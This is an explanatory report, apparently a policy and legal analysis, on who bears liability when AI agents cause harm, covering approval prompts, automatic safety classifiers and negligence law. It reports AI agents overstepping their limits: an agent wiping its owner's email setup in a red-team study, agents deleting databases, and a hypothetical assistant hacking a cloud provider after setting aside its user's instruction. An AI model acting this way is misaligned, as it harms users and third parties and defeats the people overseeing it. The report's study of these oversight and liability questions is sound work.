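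Another weakness is that the rule leaves out companies that could stop scams earlier. About 69% of scams, accounting for 30% of the money lost, start on online platforms. Another 12% of scams, accounting for 31% of the money lost, start with calls and texts. Platforms and phone companies owe nothing under the rule, so it gives them no financial reason to remove a fake advertisement or block a fraudulent call.

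### Automated driving

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a company must agree to answer for how a car drives itself before the government authorises the car to do so. The person in the driver's seat is immune from prosecution for most driving offences while the system is in control. An injured person claims from the car's insurer, which can try to recover the money from whoever caused the crash. The company therefore has a reason to limit where and when the car drives itself, but the scheme is too new for accident data to show whether it will do so.

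Mercedes-Benz voluntarily accepted a similar position when it launched its Drive Pilot system in Germany in 2022, saying it would take responsibility for crashes that the system caused while driving. Mercedes strictly limited the system's use, allowing it to operate only on certain motorways at up to 60 km/h. However, international safety rules imposed the same speed limit at the time, so it is hard to attribute the restriction to liability.

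Tesla took the opposite position with Autopilot, which steers and controls speed but requires the driver to keep watching the road. In April 2019, George McGee was using it in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. His Model S went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked car. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

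In *Benavides v. Tesla*, Tesla blamed the driver, McGee. The same argument had worked in the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, where the driver had been drinking, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. *Benavides* was the first of these cases in which the victim was a third party. The plaintiffs alleged that drivers could switch Autopilot on in unsafe conditions and that it did too little to monitor their attention, according to the law firm WSHB. Both allegations concern missing controls on when Autopilot would run, which only Tesla could have added, even though McGee could have watched the road.

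In August 2025 the jury assigned Tesla 33% of the fault. It ordered Tesla to pay about $43 million in compensation and another $200 million in punitive damages, the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网, 2026) reported. If the $43 million was a third of the total compensation, the total was about $130 million, so the award against Tesla was nearly twice the compensable loss. Punitive damages can serve as the extra charge that Holmström's solution calls for, giving a company reason to build a gate even when it shares the blame.

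Tesla had refused to settle for $60 million (Fortune, 2025). In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom declined to overturn the verdict, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Florida's attorney general, supported by Alabama and Georgia, then asked the federal appeals court to throw out the judgment or at least cut the punitive award to three times compensatory damages (Electrek, *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) objected to any duty to adopt safety features that are not standard in the industry. If the court accepted that argument, it would be hard to use a lawsuit to require a gate that few competitors had built. The appeal was still pending in the summer of 2026.

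Companies can also try to change liability law instead of their products. A Florida bill to limit the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems failed in committee in March 2026, but its sponsor could reintroduce it. Ifeng reported that a firm lobbying for Tesla in the state capital had recently taken up liability for driver-assistance systems.

The case provides little evidence about whether liability improved Autopilot. In December 2023, more than a year before the verdict, Tesla recalled about two million American cars to add stronger warnings for inattentive drivers, after an investigation by the federal safety regulator. Pending lawsuits may have added pressure, but it is impossible to credit them with the change because the regulator was also involved.

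### When paying led to better controls

Shifting liability worked best when the liable party already ran the system that needed a control. A British bank could delay a suspicious transfer on its own. An American shop could buy a chip terminal, but it also needed banks to issue chip cards, and the card networks' liability rule gave banks a reason to do so. Liability rules gave no incentive to parties that could help but owed nothing, such as the online platforms where scams begin.

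To learn which controls worked, the payers also needed losses that were frequent and reached them quickly. British firms handle thousands of claims a month and must usually pay within days, so they can soon tell whether a new control saves money. Tesla, by contrast, was still contesting its bill seven years after the crash. In the running case, a firm with a 4% yearly chance of losing a client's database would suffer that loss about once in 25 years. It would learn very little from its own experience about which gates are worth having, even if the law made it pay for the whole loss.

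It also helped that someone other than a court had settled the details in advance. The card networks specified the chip, and the British regulator fixed the split and the deadline. The drawback is that companies respond to the rule as written. American shops and banks adopted chips but generally did not add PINs, and British firms had less reason to stop scams that sent money abroad.

After earlier liability shifts, harm moved when criminals could choose another target. For AI agents, that is a danger mainly with deliberate attacks. A hacker who tricks coding agents into leaking data can look for a company with weaker controls, but nobody chooses the target when an agent deletes a database by mistake. Accidents could still shift if customers who dislike one agent's controls switch to a less restricted product whose seller is harder to sue.

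## Which party is able to gate an agent

Control over an AI agent is usually more divided than a bank's control over its own payment system. The model developer, system provider, deployer and end user can each restrict the agent in some ways, and each sees only part of what the agent does.

The annex to IMDA's discussion paper lists what each party controls, what it doesn't, and where it could make a mistake. It also adds two parties to the paper's seven categories, one that makes the software that coordinates an agent's steps and one that configures and runs that software day to day. The working group wrote the annex to help its discussions and did not adopt it as a final position.

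### What each party can see and stop

The model developer chooses the training data, tests the model for safety and sets limits on how customers may use it. It can also train the model to refuse some requests, or to stop and ask when an instruction is unclear. These restraints apply in every product that uses the model, but they are general. For example, training can make a model cautious about deleting databases, but it can't teach the model which of a client's databases is live and which is a test copy.

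Most customers of the large AI companies send requests to a model on the developer's servers through an API, a connection between two programs. The developer can monitor these requests and cut a customer off, but the requests don't always show how an agent is being used. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed a random sample of 998,481 tool calls, or individual uses of a tool by an agent, from the company's API. Anthropic could not reliably link separate requests into one agent's session, or tell whether an agent's financial trades were real or part of a test, or whether a customer's staff reviewed the work afterwards. It could follow entire sessions only in Claude Code, its own coding agent, where it is both model developer and system provider.

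The system provider selects the agent's tools, writes its standing instructions and decides what it may do by default. These defaults differ widely between similar products. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) compared six coding agents. Claude Code's built-in tools asked before changing a file in the user's project. Codex's tools changed such files without asking, and Cursor's could also change files outside the project. Three of the six agents had a sandbox that users had to switch on, and one had none.

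Zhong and colleagues also collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files. Failures of the agent product contributed to 218 of them and mistakes by the model to 168, with many reports involving both. People choose which mishaps to report, so the counts don't measure how common each failure is, but the reports do show how gates fail. In 77 of them, the product restricted its own file tools but let the agent do the same thing by typing a command.

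Some system providers leave most of the gating to their customers. According to *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), which covers 30 agents, consumer products generally have built-in guardrails, while platforms for building agents offer them as optional modules. Nine of the 30 agents had no documented guardrails, though companies may have guardrails they don't describe publicly.

The deployer decides which of its data the agent can reach and whether the agent may read, change or delete it. It can also set budgets and decide when a person must approve a step. It is usually the first party in the chain that knows which systems matter. It has less control over an off-the-shelf product than over an agent built to order, and it can't repair design flaws in the product or the model. Deployers don't use all the control they have. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026)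 surveyed 203 software developers in August and September. Of these, 53% said they restricted their agents' access and only 20% said they logged or audited what the agents did.

A partial restriction can make matters worse. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make a group of agents misbehave. An agent named Ash received a request from someone other than its owner to protect a secret contained in an email. Ash had no tool for deleting a single email but did have unrestricted use of the command line, so it wiped out its owner's whole email setup, but the secret remained recoverable.

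End users write the task, watch the agent, interrupt it and answer its approval requests, but they may not know what its credentials allow. Outside this chain, a website or tool provider can refuse an agent's login or limit how many requests it makes. Zhang and Xu list good reasons for this, such as preventing fraud and overload, but the same restrictions can protect a platform's business from competition. Platforms therefore gate agents for reasons that have little to do with who is liable for harm.

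| Gate | Who controls it | Information needed | Blind spot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained refusals and caution | Model developer | Which kinds of action are usually dangerous | Whether a particular database matters |
| Monitoring and cutting off access | Model developer, if it runs the model on its own servers | What an agent is doing over many steps | The customer's own systems and later human checks |
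| Choice of tools, default approvals, sandbox | System provider | How customers use the product | Each customer's data, credentials and backups |
| Credentials, budgets, approval rules | Deployer | What the job requires | Flaws in the model or product |
| Instructions, approvals, interruptions | End user | What a step will do and whether anyone can undo it | Earlier steps and hidden effects of a command |
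| Login rules, rate limits, blocks | Website, platform or tool provider | Whether a visitor is an agent, and who authorised it | The task the agent is working on |

More generally, IMDA's working group said that parties further down the chain know more about the specific use and its risks but are less able to change how the model behaves.

### Who could have saved the database

In the running case, the firm could have withheld the delete permission by giving the agent a credential that let it read and change records but not remove the database. The client could have done the same, since it grants the firm access to the database. According to IMDA's annex, harmed third parties have little control beyond challenging a decision or seeking a remedy, so the client is better placed than most victims. The system provider could have left out a deletion tool, but an agent with a powerful credential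 and a command line might have been able to delete the database without one. The model developer had no part in issuing the credential.

An approval step would have worked only if the system provider had built it, the firm had left it switched on, and the engineer had read the request. The provider could have made approval the default for deletions, which would have protected clients whose firms never looked at the settings.

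A backup could have reduced a $2 million loss to a day of recovery work, though it isn't a gate because it doesn't restrict the agent. The client, the firm or the company hosting the database could have kept one, ideally where the agent's credentials gave no access to it. Zhong and colleagues found that 40% of the losses and leaks whose outcome they knew were at least partly unrecoverable.

They also built a file system that holds an agent's changes until the user accepts them. In eight of 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage, and in the other three the user could still reject it. The system protects files on the user's machine, so a remote database would need its own similar protection.

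The firm therefore had the widest choice of effective gates. It could have narrowed the credential that afternoon without involving the system provider or the model developer. Firms often rely on the approval step instead, because it lets the agent keep its broad permissions.

### How people answer approval requests

In Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, people who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to actively monitoring the work.

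That interpretation is plausible for writing code, where a user can correct a mistake a minute later, but less reassuring for a deletion, which may finish before anyone can interrupt. Users interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%).

In the API sample, 73% of tool calls appeared to have a human involved in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible, though that is still about 8,000 calls. Anthropic used its own model, Claude, to make these judgments, and found that it tended to overestimate human involvement.

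In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that users approved 97% of permission requests. Most were probably harmless, so a careful reviewer might also approve nearly all of them. But 25% of interactive sessions began with permission requests switched off, and an experiment gave more direct evidence of inattention.

A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so the experiment may understate how carefully people protect their own data. Anthropic also reported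 the experiment in an article announcing a product change that the results supported.

Research from outside the company supports the same conclusion. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an experiment in which 113 Americans from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task. The 34 participants who had to decide on every action approved 40.3% of the excessive ones, and 12 of these participants let the assistant permanently delete an old timesheet.

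Another 35 participants first set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They then approved two thirds of the excessive actions that came back to them as requests. Overall, this group blocked about 20 percentage points less of the excess than participants who decided on every action. Yan assigned some late recruits only to this group, which weakens the comparison, but the rules still show that participants usually postponed the decision when they could have imposed a firm gate.

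In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 64% of developers said they often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. So did 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. The figure was 70% among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or bad practice involving agents, and 43% among those who did not. This gap remained after the researchers controlled for how often and how long people had used agents.

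The survey uses self-reports from an unrepresentative sample, and it can't show that knowing about incidents makes people careless. Still, if awareness of harm isn't associated with closer review, the threat of blame probably wouldn't make end users much more careful.

### How an approval can move the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish studied well-known accidents involving automated systems and the press coverage that followed. Her paper *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) uses the title phrase for cases in which people blame a human who had little control over the system. The term refers to the front of a car, which crumples to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the impact and the technological system stays intact, according to a summary by EPIC, an organisation that promotes ethnography.

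An approval request that takes a few seconds to answer can turn the person who answers it into a moral crumple zone. Suppose the agent asks an engineer to approve a script called "cleanup", which will delete the client's database. The name doesn't reveal this, and the engineer has already approved 50 routine requests that morning. After the engineer clicks "approve", the log records that a human authorised the step. The system provider can point to the log, and the firm can discipline the engineer, but the client has lost its data just as it would have without the request.

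In the economic model, such a request lowers the provider's liability share but does little to lower the probability of a loss. The earlier example assumed that a $30,000 approval step cut the yearly chance of losing the database from 4% to 1%. If the engineer stopped only 13.6% of deletions, as the testers did, the chance would fall to about 3.5%, and the step would save about $11,000 a year in expected losses, too little to justify its cost as a safety measure.

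The provider might build an approval step anyway, to shift blame to the engineer. Suppose it would bear half the loss without the step but only a tenth with it. Its expected cost would fall from $40,000 to about $7,000. Whether a court would accept that shift depends on how the law divides fault, but a provider might add the step merely in the hope that a court would.

Elish's argument applies to people who have only nominal control over an outcome, so it does not excuse everyone who clicks "approve". An engineer who can read the command, knows the database and has time to refuse has real control.

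### Approvals that work

People make much better decisions about approval requests that tell them what they need to know, so critics of approval steps can go too far. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) gave 80 volunteers 12 approval requests each, half of which breached the user's instructions. In one example, the user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice data into a file and asks to send that file to the auditor. Both the recipient and the tool are permitted, so the request looks fine to anyone who doesn't know what is in the file.

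Participants approved 55% of the forbidden actions when shown a conventional request, and 24.2% when shown a redesigned one that quoted the user's original instruction and stated where the file's contents had come from. With the redesigned request, they also approved slightly fewer legitimate actions (85.8% instead of 91.7%) and took about twice as long (33 seconds instead of 16).

Most of the improvement came from providing more information. A plain chronological log with the same facts reduced unsafe approvals to 32.5%, and the further gain from the better layout could be due to chance.

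Stopping about three quarters of harmful actions is close to what the running case assumed, so an approval step that good would be worth its cost. But an engineer at work would probably do worse than these volunteers, who made only 12 decisions and had good reason to stay alert because half the requests were forbidden. Dangerous requests are rare in ordinary work, and Anthropic's testers became less careful as they reviewed more requests.

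Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans it proposed, compared with 3% of its permission requests. Some of those rejections may only have been requests for a better plan, but they show that people don't approve everything. This suggests asking people less often and about more important things. According to *Singapore AI Guidance* (2026), a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins, IMDA's updated framework for deployers reserves approval steps for higher-risk or irreversible actions. It also calls for organisations to track how often reviewers overrule the agent and how long they take to respond. These measures can help identify reviewers who approve every request too quickly to provide much protection.

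In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They recommend showing clearly whether an action can be undone. They also warn against treating repeated approvals as a settled preference, because the approvals may only reflect fatigue.

The engineer can't make any of these improvements. The system provider designs the approval request, and the firm decides how often it appears and how much time its staff have to read it. If only the person who approved the action is blamed, the provider and the firm have little reason to improve the approval process.

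### Automatic approval

Anthropic responded to inattentive reviewers by automating most of these decisions. Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans have run in "auto mode" unless the user or an administrator has chosen another default. In this mode, a second AI model checks actions that could do damage and blocks those it classifies as too risky. After a block, the agent looks for a safer method or prompts the user.

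Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands shown to the 1,053 testers. The testers caught only six that it missed, so adding their review to the automatic check would have raised the share blocked by less than one percentage point.

The check did somewhat worse on real mistakes, missing 17% of 52 cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. For instance, a request to "clean up" code isn't permission to overwrite its history. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

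In a post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepted that auto mode was better than constant approval requests but pointed out that 11% of dangerous commands still got through. He preferred to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm. In the running case, that means giving the agent a credential without the delete permission, which works no matter how good the automatic check is.

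Auto mode also changes who could be responsible. The engineer never sees most requests, so is harder to blame for approving them. Anthropic, as both model developer and system provider, decides by default which actions proceed, and it can learn from far more sessions than any one firm. A firm's administrators share control, since they can turn auto mode off or add their own rules. IMDA's working group suggested that control over agents built on the most advanced models might shift towards model developers, and auto mode shows how that could happen.

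### Models that anyone can download

A developer that runs its model on its own servers can keep changing its gates after launch. It loses that ability if it publishes the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that anyone needs to run the model. IMDA's annex notes that a developer can cut off a customer who uses its API but not someone who has downloaded the model. The developer also cannot monitor a downloaded copy or replace it with a safer version. Others can train the copy further, which may weaken its refusals.

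The remaining gates pass to whoever runs the model. In the experiment by Shapira and colleagues, Ash ran on Kimi K2.5, a model with downloadable weights. The researchers gave Ash an unrestricted command line and could have withheld it whichever model they used. A company that builds its own agent on a downloaded model therefore keeps the deployer's gates, but it must also supply the default settings and monitoring that a finished product might have included. A small firm may lack the skill to do this.

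Holding the developer of a downloadable model liable for harm can influence only what it does before release. The developer could train the model to be more cautious, test it for longer, or decide not to publish the weights. Withholding the weights would prevent harm from careless users but would also deny the model to careful ones. If the firm's coding agent ran on a downloaded model, the developer could owe the client the full $2 million and still be unable to stop the next deletion, while the firm could prevent it by changing one credential.

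## Who pays a stranger harmed by an agent under existing law

A firm isn't liable for a deletion merely because it could have prevented it. A third party has no contract to rely on, so it usually has to sue in tort, the law of civil wrongs outside contract. Judges have had few chances to apply tort law to agents. The best-known AI rulings concern false statements by chatbots and search summaries, so they are an uncertain guide to cases where an agent takes a harmful action.

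### Why the deployer is usually the first defendant

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia held the airline liable for its chatbot's bad advice about bereavement fares. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, the chatbot on Air Canada's website told him he could buy a ticket first and claim the discount within 90 days. According to another page of the website, the airline gave no such refund after travel. Air Canada refused to pay and suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected that idea, found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages.

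The Higher Regional Court in Hamm, Germany, reached a similar result in May 2026. A cosmetic clinic's chatbot had falsely told a website visitor that the clinic's two directors were specialists in plastic surgery. According to the judgment, published by the consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the clinic argued that a contractor had built and trained the chatbot using only accurate text, and that the chatbot worked autonomously. The judges held the clinic responsible because it had chosen to use the chatbot and could set limits on its answers. They took as proof of this control that the clinic had easily stopped the false answers after the complaint with a new instruction and a keyword filter. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) notes that the ruling is consistent with the Canadian one and that the judges refused to treat the chatbot as a third party.

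Victims tend to start with the deployer because it is the party they can identify. Moffatt knew whose website had given the advice but would have had to investigate to learn who had supplied the chatbot. The deployer also chose the system and benefits from it, which makes the claim easy to explain to a judge. In the running case, the client would sue the firm first. The client's customers might sue the client, because they trusted it with their data and may never have heard of the firm.

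### Google's AI summaries

Google's position differs from that of the airline and the clinic because it built the AI it offers to the public. In January 2026, a Munich publishing house searched for its own name with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested, and found that Google's AI summaries gave the answer "yes". The summaries described the publisher as luring customers into subscriptions and connected it with a dubious company, a connection that appeared on none of the linked web pages.

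German courts normally require a search engine to act only after someone reports an obvious violation, because it can't check the whole web. On 28 May, a regional court refused to extend this protection to AI summaries (LG München I, 2026). The court reasoned that Google had produced a new statement, that only Google could influence the algorithms behind it, and that Google could have compared the summary with its sources. It did not excuse Google on the ground that users could have clicked on the links and checked for themselves.

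They were also concerned that nobody could be held responsible. The publisher could not sue the linked websites, because those sites had never made the false statement. If Google had to remove only obvious violations, the publisher would have no adequate remedy against anyone for a false statement that took some checking to disprove.

*Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) connects this ruling with others from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm, but goes further than the rulings do in concluding that a company that puts a generative system between itself and the public "now owns what that system says". The Munich judges ordered Google to stop repeating the statements. The order was an interim injunction, which does not require proof of fault, and they awarded no damages. Google said it would appeal (Tech Times, *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable*,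 2026), and the judges in Hamm allowed a further appeal in their case.

### From false statements to harmful actions

Courts have long held newspapers responsible for what they print and shops responsible for the signs in their windows. The chatbot rulings extend this responsibility for statements to text that no person wrote. An agent that deletes a database hasn't made a statement on anyone's behalf, so the victim usually needs to prove negligence.

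The remedy also differs. An injunction is useful against a false summary that might reappear, but it doesn't help a client who has already lost data and wants $2 million. The clinic could also prevent a repeat by filtering a single word, but no comparable filter exists for harmful actions.

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce is a group of lawyers and judges that publishes non-binding statements of English law. According to a summary by the law firm Slaughter and May, its 2026 statement on AI harms suggests that a court judging negligence should look at the careless decisions that made a false output possible, such as those in design, testing and deployment. The same approach works for harm caused by an agent's actions. In the running case, a court would ask who gave the agent a credential that could delete the database, and whether a careful firm would have done so.

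### A negligence claim, step by step

IMDA's working group applied negligence law to its hypothetical about Alice, whose assistant hacks a cloud provider at midnight to get the details it needs to book a class. The hack prolongs the cloud provider's downtime and costs it money. It also exposes other customers' documents, and some of those customers lose money to identity thieves. The system provider, Company Y, had warned Alice in its terms of use that the agent might act unexpectedly and that she remained responsible for its actions.

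The claimants must first show that the defendant owed them a duty of care. Singapore law, which the group applied, requires both foreseeable harm and a close enough relationship between the parties. Company Y has no relationship with strangers who store documents with the same cloud provider as Alice, and a duty to all of them would come close to a duty to the whole world. In favour of a duty, Company Y sells its agent for use at scale and, like other software companies, can be expected to keep fixing its flaws. A duty is easier to establish in the running case, because the firm works directly on the client's database.

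The next step is breach, meaning that the defendant was less careful than it should have been. The group asked what each party could reasonably have done.

- The model developer could have trained the model to follow instructions and avoid illegal acts, and disclosed how reliably it did so.
- The tooling provider's browser software worked correctly. It might be at fault only if it should have blocked the route the agent took, for instance through a website known to be harmful.
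- Company Y could have tested whether the agent obeyed users, and given them a way to approve its steps.
- Alice had to be only as careful as a reasonable non-technical user. She had told the agent to ask before high-impact actions, and it is doubtful that she also had to stay up and watch it.
- The cloud provider had taken industry-standard security measures, but a court might ask whether it should have guarded against agents in particular.

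Warnings can count as reasonable care. But a warning that agents sometimes act unpredictably applies to every agent, and Alice can't learn from it what to guard against. The group worried that if such disclaimers were enough, every company in the chain would use one and leave the end user with all the risk.

Third, the claimants must prove causation, meaning that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's carelessness. The agent's written reasoning mentioned Alice's instruction and then set it aside, which suggests that a better instruction would have made no difference. However, a model's written reasoning does not always accurately describe how it reached its decision. *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms* (Herbosch, 2025) points out that it can also be unclear whether a loss came from careless development or from flaws that a careful developer's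 agent would have had too.

Suppose a court finds in the running case that the firm carelessly left out an approval step. The client normally still has to prove that the step would probably have prevented the deletion. If engineers stop only 13.6% of dangerous requests, as the testers in Anthropic's experiment did, the client can't prove that and recovers nothing. Evidence that people approve requests without reading them would therefore help a firm that left out the approval step.

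Herbosch suggests borrowing a rule that courts use when a doctor's mistake may have changed the outcome. They multiply the patient's loss by the chance that proper treatment would have prevented it. Under this rule, the client would recover 13.6% of $2 million, or $272,000. If the missing gate would have stopped three quarters of deletions, the client would recover $1.5 million, compared with the full $2 million under the ordinary rule. Herbosch's rule matches the payment to the protection the gate would have given, which someone still has to estimate.

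Finally, the harm must have been foreseeable. Courts generally ask whether the defendant could have foreseen the type of harm, not how it came about. IMDA's example is a trading agent that causes losses by stealing from other users' accounts. The company running it might not have foreseen the theft, but it should have foreseen financial losses. Loss of data is just as foreseeable when a coding agent has permission to delete a database.

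Alice's case is harder because hacking a cloud provider is very different from booking a class. Since AI companies disclosed in 2026 that their models had hacked into other organisations' systems, it has become harder for a company selling a general-purpose agent to call hacking unforeseeable. Some members of the group went further, arguing that everyone knows agents behave unexpectedly, so anyone who builds or uses one has accepted that risk. This broader argument is weaker because it would make every possible harm foreseeable, and the foreseeability requirement would no longer limit liability.

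### When everyone was careful

The working group accepted that the hack in Alice's case could have happened even if every party took reasonable care. Nobody would then be liable in negligence, so the cloud provider would bear the cost of its downtime and the victims of identity theft would bear their own losses.

According to the UK statement, English law also generally leaves a loss that was nobody's fault with the person who suffered it, unless a contract provides otherwise. Some defective products are subject to strict liability, but in the statement's analysis this is relevant to AI mainly when the AI is part of a physical product.

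Some members of IMDA's group looked to *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), which made landowners strictly liable when something dangerous that they brought onto their land escapes. In that case, water burst from a reservoir and flooded a neighbour's mine. An agent that leaves its task and breaks into someone else's server is somewhat like the escaping water. Other members hesitated to classify agents as dangerous things. Putting a booking assistant in the same category as a reservoir would be odd, but an agent with control of a hospital's systems would fit better.

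### Should the law treat agents like employees?

If an employee carelessly deletes a client's database, the employer generally has to pay even if it chose, trained and supervised that employee well. This is called vicarious liability. According to Slaughter and May, the UK statement concludes that vicarious liability doesn't apply to what an AI tool does, because the tool isn't a person. An employer can still be vicariously liable for an employee who uses AI carelessly.

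If the engineer carelessly approves the deletion, the firm is liable for the engineer's mistake. If the firm instead lets the agent delete data without asking anyone, there is no careless employee, and the client must prove that the firm's own arrangements were careless. Removing the human could therefore make the client's case harder to win, though a court might well decide that removing the engineer was itself careless.

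Some scholars would close this gap by treating agents like employees. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) sets out the argument without fully committing to it. A company that gives a task to an agent would be as liable for harm as if it had given the task to a person, so it could not reduce its liability by replacing staff with software. The paper cites a Pennsylvania case, *Spencer v. Johnson* (2021), in which a jury put 19% of the fault on an employee and 45% on the employer. The court added the two shares, which brought the employer's to 64%. That passed the state's 60% threshold for joint and several liability, so the victim could collect the full damages from the employer.

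The employee rule would also make a claim easier to prove. A claimant would only have to show that the agent did something that would be wrongful if a person did it, such as hacking a server, and would not have to find a flaw in the model's training. Because an employer pays even if it was careful, the rule would affect how much firms use agents, as strict liability does.

But an agent, unlike an employee, may have several possible employers. In the running case, the firm is an obvious candidate. In Alice's case, the employer could be Alice, who gave the agent its task, or Company Y, which built it. Treating Alice as the employer would put the loss on someone who probably can't pay it and had little control over the agent. The analogy works best for businesses that use agents for work their staff would otherwise do.

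Herbosch prefers to compare agents with products, because developers are generally in the best position to reduce the risks and can spread the cost through their prices. Users would also be liable for harm when they knew the risks and could make an informed decision. This approach works well for flaws in a model, which only its developer can repair, but less well for a credential that gives an agent too much access, which the developer may not know about. In that case, much would depend on how readily courts treated businesses as informed users.

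### What American statutes change

California's AB 316 bars the defence that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, so Air Canada's suggestion about its chatbot would fail there. Defendants can still raise other defences, including arguments about causation, foreseeability and other people's share of the fault. In Alice's case, Company Y could not argue that the agent acted on its own, but it could still argue that no reasonable company would have expected the agent to hack a cloud provider. The claimant would also still have to establish the missing steps in a negligence claim.

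A 2026 Colorado law, which replaced the state's earlier AI Act, divides fault between developers and deployers according to how much each was to blame, Nguyen and colleagues report. The rule covers only claims under the state's antidiscrimination law about important decisions that an automated system materially influenced. It might apply if an agent rejected job applicants because of their race, but not if an agent deleted a database. Such a rule can reward careful companies, but it requires the court to compare, for example, a flaw in training with a careless configuration and assign a percentage of fault to each.

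Existing law is most likely to leave a gap in hacking cases. The main federal statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, lets prosecutors bring charges and some victims sue. Its central offences require someone to have accessed a computer without permission intentionally, or at least knowingly. In Alice's case nobody did, because Alice wanted to book a class and Company Y wanted to sell an assistant. The statute also doesn't allow victims to sue under it for negligently designed software.

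Gabriel Weil's warning that nobody might be liable for some harms is based on this gap. Victims can still sue for negligence, so the gap is narrower than the warning may suggest. Nobody is liable when the negligence claim fails too, as it could if everyone had been careful.

Because a program has no intentions, courts have sometimes looked at the programmer's instead. IMDA discusses *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a Singapore case about trading software that sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate after a technical failure at the exchange. To decide whether the seller knew of the mistake, the majority asked what its programmer had known when writing the program. That test made sense for software that followed fixed rules, but it is much less informative about an agent that chooses a step nobody considered. A dissenting judge would have asked what any reasonable trader would have thought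 of the trade, and courts can apply a test like that to an agent's conduct without finding anyone's intention behind it.

### How mock jurors divide the fault

American juries often decide what percentage of the fault each party bears, and they can't assign any of it to an AI system. Nguyen and colleagues wanted to know where the blame goes when people would like to put some of it on the AI. In November 2026 they reported an experiment with 199 American adults, all with university degrees, whom they recruited online. Each participant judged two of four invented cases, with a loss of $100,000 in each:

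- A scammer uses a fan's fake recordings of an influencer to convince her husband that someone has kidnapped her.
- A man with a kidney condition follows an AI diet plan and a friend's advice to fast, and ends up in hospital.
- An editor uploads a friend's unpublished novel to an AI system, which later reproduces parts of it for strangers.
- A restaurant owner asks an AI system to fix a slow website, and it deletes a neighbour's business records from the server they share.

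In every case the victim sued both the person who used the AI and the company that built and ran it. Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company and the AI. They then learned that the AI could not legally be at fault and divided the fault again among the other three.

Of the 190 participants who passed the attention checks in both cases, 36% blamed the AI in at least one. The AI received some blame in 97 of 389 verdicts, and in 71 of those, some of its share later moved to the victim, the user or both. Part of this shift is arithmetic, since the remaining parties' percentages rise when one party drops out. But in 26 verdicts, the victim's or the user's share rose more than proportionally.

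Three participants' verdicts in the case of the leaked novel show how this could affect incentives. Each participant first assigned 10% of the fault to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. One then moved the AI's entire share to the company, raising the company's share to 55%. Another divided the AI's share proportionally, raising the company's to 47%. The third reduced the company's share to 30% and raised the shares of the victim and the user. The $30,000 gate in the earlier example was worth building only if the company bore more than half the loss, and only the first verdict met that condition.

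The effect is real but modest, as the 26 verdicts make up about 7% of those analysed. Some of the changes may have been ordinary second thoughts, because nobody repeated the task with the AI still on the list. Real jurors also hear from lawyers and discuss the case with each other.

Participants then divided the fault a third time, after learning how their percentages would translate into money. Some learned about rules with a sharp threshold, such as one that lets the victim collect everything from a defendant who bears at least 51% of the fault. Only 10 of 258 verdicts under such rules changed enough to cross a threshold, compared with 3 of 131 in the comparison group. One participant who crossed the threshold raised the company's share from 10% to exactly 51%, based on an assumption about the company's assurances that had no basis in the case.

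Nguyen and colleagues conclude that lawmakers could impose joint and several liability on those who carelessly deploy or use generative AI, with little risk that jurors would invent fault to make a rich company pay. The rule would protect victims when jurors shift blame to a user who can't pay, but not when they shift it only to the victim, as they did in 23 of the 97 verdicts.

### Does liability for control reward giving it up?

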